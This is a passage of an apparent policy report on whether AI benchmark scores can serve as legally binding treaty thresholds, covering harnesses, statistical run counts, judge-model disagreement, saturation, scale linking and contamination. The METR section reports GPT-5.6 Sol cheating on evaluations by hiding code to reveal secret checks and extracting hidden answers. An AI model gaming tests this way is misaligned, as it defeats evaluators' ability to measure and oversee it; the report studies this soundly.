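ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and the Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. NAAIMES makes a similar distinction between marking answers, which testers should always do in the same way for every model, and running the models, which may require different conditions to learn what each one can do. A ceiling trigger is meant to find out what a model can do, which favours the Adapter, and OpenAI uses the same kind of settings in its own products. But using the Adapter means that the developer designs part of the setup used to measure its own model.

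Third parties can also write harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A model that was well below a treaty's threshold in January could therefore be above it in June without further training. The parties could prevent this by fixing the harness in Protocol P, but then the official score would stay at 30% while everyone with Nvidia's software had a much more capable system.

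TNW also reports a mistake of its own that a council of ministers could easily make. Its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

### How many runs are enough

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. One of UK AISI's tests is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) did so in 6 of 10. If a treaty set its trigger at a 50% success rate on this test, the earlier version would seem well below it and the later one above.

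Ten runs are too few to support either conclusion. For three successes in ten, the exact 95% interval for the model's true success rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the upper end would get three or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the lower end would get three or more only 2.5% of the time. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both intervals include 50%. The results also don't establish that the later version is better, since two models that both have a true success rate of 50% would differ by this much or more about a quarter of the time.

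The parties can work out how many runs they would need. Say that they want to tell a model with a true success rate of 40% from one with 60%, using 50% as the dividing line and accepting a 5% chance of error each way. In n independent runs, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), or 0.49/√n. For an error of 5%, the dividing line has to be 1.645 standard deviations from the true rate, so

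0.10 = 1.645 × 0.49 / √n

which makes √n about 8.06 and n about 65. To separate 45% from 55%, they would need about 270 runs, because halving the distance roughly quadruples the number.

Governments could afford 65 runs. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, so 65 runs at those prices would cost between about $1.1 million and $3.25 million. But 65 runs on one simulated network would show only how well the model attacks that network.

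A test with more tasks gives a less uncertain score. A model that solves 110 of 200 tasks, with one attempt at each, scores 55%, with a margin of about seven points either way if the tasks are a fair sample of a wider kind of work. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the margin only up to a point. Seah and colleagues tested two models and found that the uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Many of the uncertainty intervals were still wide after ten attempts.

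### Choosing between false alarms and misses

With only a few runs, drafters have to decide whether they would rather risk a false alarm, which stops a model that is really below the threshold, or a miss, which lets through one that is above it. The table shows how often each would happen with ten runs.

| Successes that trigger the halt | Chance of stopping a model with a true rate of 40% | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 60% |
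|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 62% | 5% |
| 5 or more | 37% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 17% | 37% |
| 7 or more | 5% | 62% |

With ten runs, "at least 50%" means five or more successes, so the example clause would be about twice as likely to stop the 40% model as to miss the 60% one. The negotiators probably wouldn't have intended this difference.

The parties could instead write the uncertainty into the clause. If training must stop unless testers can show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 50%, two successes in ten are enough to stop it. If training may continue until testers show with the same confidence that the rate is above 50%, stopping it takes at least nine. Both versions have the same threshold, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. A state with leading AI companies would presumably want to wait for nine successes, while its rivals would want to stop training after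 two. More runs would narrow this gap, so they are one of the few things in the negotiation that both sides could want.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If inspectors test ten checkpoints of a model that never gets above 40%, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will halt the training. Developers can also exploit repeated testing if they are free to report the result they like best. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Under a ceiling trigger, a developer would do the same to get a lower score. The protocol would have to fix the number of runs beforehand and count all of them.

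### Who marks the answers

Marking is simple when a task has one right answer, such as a password hidden on the target computer. Many realistic tasks have no single right answer, and testers often use another AI model to judge them because people take a long time to do it. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, institutes compared two judge models with human markers in nine languages. The larger judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

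Some of the disagreements concerned agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The human markers failed these agents for doing part of the task, but some judge models passed them because they hadn't finished it. The judge models were more lenient than the human markers in most languages, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Similar behaviour might therefore get a different score depending on the language of the test, which would be awkward for a treaty between the United States and China. The human markers also disagreed with each other at times. They could reasonably differ, for example, over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

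These markers had to decide whether an agent had behaved safely, which is more a matter of opinion than whether it found a password. Their disagreements therefore matter more for a release condition than for a ceiling trigger. The invented clause that ends a halt once a model refuses at least 99% of the dangerous requests in Test R would need a judge that is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the judge models in this exercise disagreed with people at least 15% of the time.

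Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a further joint test on leaks of sensitive data, partly because of such inconsistencies between human and automated marking. In a test of this kind, Singapore AISI gave the judge model between 5 and 15 specific yes-or-no conditions for each task. This method has brought judge models' marks closer to those of human markers. If a treaty used it, the parties would have to agree on the conditions for every task, so some of their arguments over results would instead take place while they drafted the test.

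### One model, three time horizons

Some tests produce a length of time instead of a percentage. METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. From the results, METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing it with how long the model can keep running.

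To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time that a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, for instance, a model would succeed at 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. The fit finds the h and β that best match the recorded passes and fails.

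The intervals around these estimates are wide even in ordinary cases. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimates also depend on the fitting method, and a correction METR made in March 2026 cut some recent models' values by up to a fifth.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran into a different difficulty, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. By cheating, METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret checks, for example, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. An invented clause that halts training at a horizon of 24 hours would apply to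 them like this:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Training continues |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Training stops |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Training stops |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. If the attempts are counted as successes instead, METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The model's success rate would fall to one half only at a task length far beyond those in the test, so METR has to estimate that length by extrapolating the curve.

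METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is whether the model can write the program, since a model that has stolen the answer hasn't shown that it can. But the model may have been able to write the program without cheating, in which case the rule understates its ability. And if the treaty is about hacking, breaking into the test environment is arguably the skill that the test should detect. The rule also has a perverse effect under a ceiling trigger, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so its developer may carry on training.

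METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was a sensible approach for an evaluator, but a secretariat bound by the 24-hour clause would have had to pick one of the three figures. It would help if the protocol specified how to treat cheating, but METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks.

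### When several governments test the same model

More than one government would probably want to run a treaty's test, and NAAIMES has some experience of this. In October and November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

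On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three institutes' scores differed by more than five points, although all of them gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They shared their code, went through the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limits on how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. With a trigger at 95%, the British score would still have fallen short while the other two crossed it. The institutes fixed the problem with weekly meetings and complete access to each other's work, on a model that anyone could download and with nothing at stake. Rival governments would have much less reason to look for errors in a result that one of them liked.

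The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, was larger and came from deliberate differences in the institutes' instructions, not from a bug. The British team gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3%, plus or minus 0.4. Singapore added four worked examples to its basic instructions and got 77.5%. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time improving its instructions, and got 82.7%, plus or minus 0.3. With a trigger at 80%, only the American result would have required a halt. The margins of error cover the variation within one institute's method, not the difference between methods. The network suggested that testers register their methods in advance, and it found that reporting the spread of scores across several approaches described the model more fully. A trigger based on a single score would still require the treaty's drafters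 to decide which point in that spread to compare with the threshold.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the network's exercise on safety rules in different languages. The network then tested AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. The cybersecurity part of that exercise was more encouraging. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools, and doubling the amount of text the agent could process produced almost no additional successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. This is weaker evidence about agreement between testers, however, because each institute varied a different setting after a common baseline, and both models were openly available and rarely solved the harder tasks. A stronger model might have made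 better use of the higher text limit.

The institutes also found bugs in the test's simulated computers, such as missing files. The two models had run into these bugs in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, which Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have found. Testers could exclude the affected tasks or keep them, and the score depends on which they choose.

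NAAIMES's 2026 guidance draws on some of this experience but doesn't cover agents, trials with human novices or the interpretation of results, which a score trigger would rely on most. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to focus on agents next. The United States is a member of the network but China is not, so Chinese testers have not helped develop these methods.

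## Tests that stop distinguishing between models

Even when two institutes follow the same protocol and get the same score, that score may mean little, because models improve while the tasks stay the same. A test is saturated once the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Suppose Test T is new and very hard. Most models solve one or two of its 200 tasks, so it is almost impossible to tell from the results which model is best. As models improve, the scores spread out, and one model might solve 100 tasks while a better one solves 146. Later, two much stronger models, just as far apart in ability, solve 196 and 199. A gap of three tasks could easily be due to luck or a few mistakes in the answer key.

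By then, the example clause would apply to almost every new model, since almost all of them would solve more than 50% of the tasks. Developers would have to stop training a modest system for answering customers' questions as well as the most powerful system in the world, and the council couldn't use the scores to decide which needs attention first. Raising the threshold to 99% wouldn't help much, because whether a developer has to stop would then depend on one or two faulty tasks.

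Saturation makes a release condition too lenient, whereas it makes a ceiling trigger too strict. Once every new model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in Test R, the hypothetical clause lifts the restriction for all of them, including any that would comply with a slightly different dangerous request.

If every developer obeyed a halt at 50%, Test T would not saturate, because nobody would train a model far beyond that score. But the test could saturate before the treaty takes effect, or under a clause that only requires something lighter, such as an inspection, and lets training continue. The parties might also decide that models scoring 50% are harmless and want to raise the threshold. They would then need a test that still distinguishes between models at the higher level.

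### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, looks like a good candidate for a treaty test. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer marks it, so grading requires no human judgment. Tier 4 holds the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

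The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private, or 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in a corrected set, or 97.6%. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

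OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company's Astra model also saturates the tests ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, and that it scored 100% on ExploitBench.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch found in two problems in January 2026. The marking program was wrong for the first problem, and the problem statement was wrong for the second. Epoch re-marked old answers to the first, ran the stronger models again on the second, and adjusted their scores. Each problem was worth about two points, so a model just below a treaty's threshold could have crossed it weeks after its test without any change to the model.

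The second repair was much larger. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. (OpenAI's audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had found serious faults there too.)

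If correct answers to those 19 faulty problems never earned a mark, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on version 1. A treaty trigger set at 70% would have looked strict but could never have fired. A trigger at 50% would not have fired for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38%. But if all 18 problems it solved were sound, it had solved about 60% of the sound problems.

The words "version 1" in the example clause would bind the parties to the faulty problems until they agreed to change the text. If the clause specified "the latest version" instead, Epoch's staff could change a legal limit by correcting their own test.

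### The longest tasks in METR's suite

METR's time horizon seems less likely to stop distinguishing between models, since a length of time has no maximum like 100%. However, METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if it has enough tasks that the model sometimes fails.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. With the new tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

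The improvement didn't last. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, just over three months after the suite's release, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Most of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are too easy to help distinguish between strong models. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. Another success on a two-minute task provides almost no evidence about whether the model's 50% horizon is 10 hours or 20, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few long tasks.

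Errors in the task lengths also matter more near the limit of the suite, where they probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models, according to METR (2026). One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The invented clause about GPT-5.6 Sol sets its limit at 24 hours. A model measured at exactly that limit could have a corrected horizon of about 17 hours, or less than 10.

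In another note, METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. That is sensible advice for readers of a chart, but under a treaty with a fixed threshold, a much smaller difference can determine whether a model crosses it.

Adding harder tasks also changes the results of models METR has already tested. With the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Under a three-hour limit, GPT-5 would have been legal in December and over the limit in February, though nobody had retrained it. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers a better suite worth a slight change in what is measured. Governments might disagree if the change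 forced one of them to stop a training run.

METR released a further update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models are unlikely to saturate a test like that soon. But METR's researchers had to decide what counts as useful, and a score trigger is meant to avoid that kind of decision.

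### Treaties change more slowly than tests

Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Negotiators took longer than that to write the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, from January 1994 to September 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force. Amendments can also be slow. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new emission targets, in December 2012. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period the targets covered.

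A delay like that is too long for an AI treaty. If diplomats had chosen Tier 4 on the day it launched, they would have had to finish the text, sign it and get it through their parliaments before September 2026 for the treaty to have even one month with a working test. Running a test is quick by comparison. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model. A treaty that names a test therefore needs some way to replace that test without a full amendment.

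### How evaluators have assessed Anthropic's models

Developers face the same problem when they assess their own models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model to describe the model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment before METR approved the final text.

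METR then did a longer study inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic told METR how the models were trained and what computing power was involved, shared unreleased models' results, and let it interview staff. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

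METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index of many benchmarks, on which the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure in the system card for Haiku 5.5 had been 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In the card for Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, the figure was at least 1.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

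This approach can still work when a test is saturated, because METR can weigh each piece of evidence and ignore any that is bad. But it would be hard to use between rival states. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government couldn't see that evidence and would have to trust METR's reading of it.

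### Putting different tests on one scale

The index in METR's study suggests a more mechanical solution called linking, a statistical step that places scores from an old and a new test on one scale. If linking works, the parties can replace Test T with a harder test and convert the old score of 50% into an equivalent score on the new one.

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that one equation describes how any model does on any test:

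P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

P is the share of the test that the model gets right. C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When C equals D, P is 50%. The slope, a, is how quickly P rises as C increases. It is high when a test's tasks are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model can suddenly solve most of them, and low when the test mixes easy and hard tasks.

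The equation also shows why saturation hides differences between models. If Test T has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 140 and 150 would score 50% and 73%, while models at 180 and 190 would score 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap in capability is 10 points in both pairs. These scores correspond roughly to the 100, 146, 196 and 199 tasks out of 200 in the earlier example.

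Nobody can observe C, D or a directly. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer starts with rough guesses for every capability, difficulty and slope, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, but the overlaps allow the tests to be compared. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help place all three tests on the same scale.

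The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty, for instance, leaves all the predictions the same. Epoch therefore has to fix two points, as Celsius did with freezing and boiling water. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### How the slope moves the legal line

Suppose the parties replace Test T, with its difficulty of 140, by a harder Test U. A model that scores 50% on Test T has a capability of 140. If Test U has a difficulty of 155, the same model should score

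P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(140 − 155))) = 1 / (1 + exp(15a))

That comes to about 18% with a slope of 0.1 and about 5% with a slope of 0.2. The table gives the equivalent of the old 50% for these slopes and a few others, all of them invented.

| Slope of Test U | New line if Test U has a difficulty of 145 | New line if Test U has a difficulty of 155 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 10% |
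| 0.2 | 27% | 5% |

Suppose a model solves 24 of the 200 tasks (12%) in the harder version of Test U. If the statisticians estimate a slope of 0.2, the model is far over the threshold and training must stop. If they estimate 0.1, training may continue. The ministers agreed on a threshold of 50%, but the equivalent score on the new test depends on the estimated slope.

If the original threshold was not 50%, the conversion also depends on the old test's slope. A score of 70% on Test T corresponds to a capability of about 148 if the slope is 0.1 and 144 if it is 0.2, so uncertainty about the slope would make the conversion's starting point uncertain.

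A slope of 0.1 is at least plausible. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research, adapts Epoch's index and uses a scale equivalent to a slope of 0.1 for pass-or-fail results. But that slope is a choice of units, so it is not evidence about the slope of any test on Epoch's scale. *FrontierCS 2* also does not rank individual tasks by difficulty, because the estimates are too uncertain.

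New tests are the hardest to place on the scale. Estimating a test's slope well requires models that score in the middle of its range, and few models do so on a test hard enough to be worth introducing. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Suppose it put Test U at 155 when the true difficulty was 150. With a slope of 0.1, an 18% line meant to stop models at a capability of 140 would stop them at 135. At the rate of progress in the paper, the leading companies' models gain five points in roughly four months.

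A successful treaty would make this worse. If every Party halted at a capability of 140, no lawful model would score above 18% on the harder Test U, so the scores needed to estimate that test's slope could come only from models the treaty forbids.

Epoch's own tests can leave a wide gap in difficulty between them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems and gives each model a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it, after scoring 97.6% on Tier 4. If both tests had a slope of 0.1, those scores would put them about 72 points apart in difficulty. If both slopes were 0.2, the gap would be about 36 points. One model's scores near the two ends of the range aren't enough to determine which slope is right.

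The parties could avoid much of this by making each new test only slightly harder than the last. In the table, the lines for a test of difficulty 145 range from 27% to 38%, so the highest is only 1.4 times the lowest. For a test of difficulty 155, the highest is almost four times the lowest. The secretariat would have to introduce each new test while models still had middling scores on the old one, and run every model on both for a while. It would also have to pay for new tests more often.

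### When one number isn't enough

Linking also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. Their method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark involving images, it overestimated the scores of several Claude models and underestimated those of Google's Gemini models. The researchers read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

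For a treaty about hacking, a general index could therefore miss a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else. Drafters could build a narrower scale from hacking tests alone, but they would have fewer scores to estimate it from. Either scale would also depend on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. Whoever approves the scale would have to watch for changes like that.

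Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection to scales of this kind in *General capability*, arguing that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has equal steps. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. If he is right, saying that Test U is 15 points harder than Test T means little.

Most of this objection can be met, because a score trigger only has to establish whether a model is above or below a line, not how far. Converting scores from one test to another does depend on distances, but there is a cruder method that doesn't require estimating a slope. The parties could keep a model that scored 50% on Test T, run it on Test U, and use its score there as the new line. If the model got 18% on 200 tasks, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so several reference models would be better than one. They should come from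 different companies, since a model that is unusually good at the new kind of task would set the line too high.

The secretariat would have to keep its own copies of those models running, because it couldn't rely on companies to keep offering them. When METR enlarged its suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The secretariat would then have to guard models at exactly the level of ability where the treaty requires training to stop.

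## Leaked questions and training toward the test

A test saturates when models get better at its tasks. But scores can also rise while ability stays the same, and a council that sees only the percentage can't tell whether the models have improved. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data by accident. A developer may also deliberately train a model on tasks like those in the test, or test many versions of a model and report only the result it likes.

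### Two audits of SWE-bench

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. For each bug, the model gets a description and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links this skill to the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

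OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for repairs that the description hadn't asked for.

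Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the release notes for a later version of the software, and those notes named the parameter that the hidden tests required. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, so a model with a true score of 75% could have crossed a treaty's ceiling trigger of 80% by recalling answers.

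OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That is possible, but the evidence also points to contamination in OpenAI's own models.

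OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Over eight months, the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers had found 249. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

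A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but the engineers named that as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the others, the model presumably guessed what the tests required or had seen it before. Faulty tasks therefore make contamination worse, because they mainly lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers.

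A treaty that had followed OpenAI's advice in February would have needed another new test in July.

### What a leak adds to the score

Contamination can be unintentional. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including test files that developers collect with the rest of the web, blog posts that discuss the answers, and question sets that developers use in later training. Getting a model to recite an answer proves that it has seen the task, but doesn't show how much that raised its score.

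*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect using 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing to indicate which was right. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, then tested both copies on all the tasks. Since both copies faced the same tasks, any difference on a given task had to come from having seen its answer in training. This exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost as large after Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to their structure.

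A drafter shouldn't simply subtract ten points from every score, however, because Singh's models could only guess at tasks they hadn't seen, and their training data repeated each answer many times. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models trained with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

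Researchers can disguise the tasks in tests already in use. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this to SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. A fourth model lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak.

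To test whether the disguise had made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks written after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The score stayed at 17.27%. This is good evidence that familiarity explains much of the drop on the older tasks, although with only 19 successes, the test could easily have missed a fall of a few points.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, instead look for tasks whose answers the model has probably seen. They give the model the beginnings of unusual lines of code from a software project. If it completes enough of them exactly, the project was probably in its training data. They then check whether the fix was in the project's code before the model's training cutoff. Removing such tasks cut the success rates of the ten best entries by more than 20% on tasks of medium difficulty, which would take a score of 50% below 40%. The remaining tasks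 may differ in difficulty from those removed, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

The effect shrank from 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues think newer models rely less on memory. The disguised tasks fit that explanation, since DeepSeek's model, the strongest of the three tested on the full benchmark, lost the fewest points. Some developers also report small effects. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a family of compact models, reports that scores on most benchmarks changed by no more than 2.5 points after the developers removed overlapping questions. Developers have little reason to check their own scores very thoroughly, but the result may well be right. The effect differs so much between models and tests that a treaty couldn't specify a standard correction.

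### Practising on similar tasks

A developer can raise a model's test score without training on any of the test's questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the half it hadn't seen. Training on differently worded versions of the questions worked equally well. The model's score on a related benchmark didn't change, but this is a weak comparison because the model was close to guessing on that benchmark.

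The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model has learned something that helps with new questions of the same kind but mostly doesn't help elsewhere. In another experiment, they mixed reworded test questions into ordinary training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often such near-copies occur naturally. Scores on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

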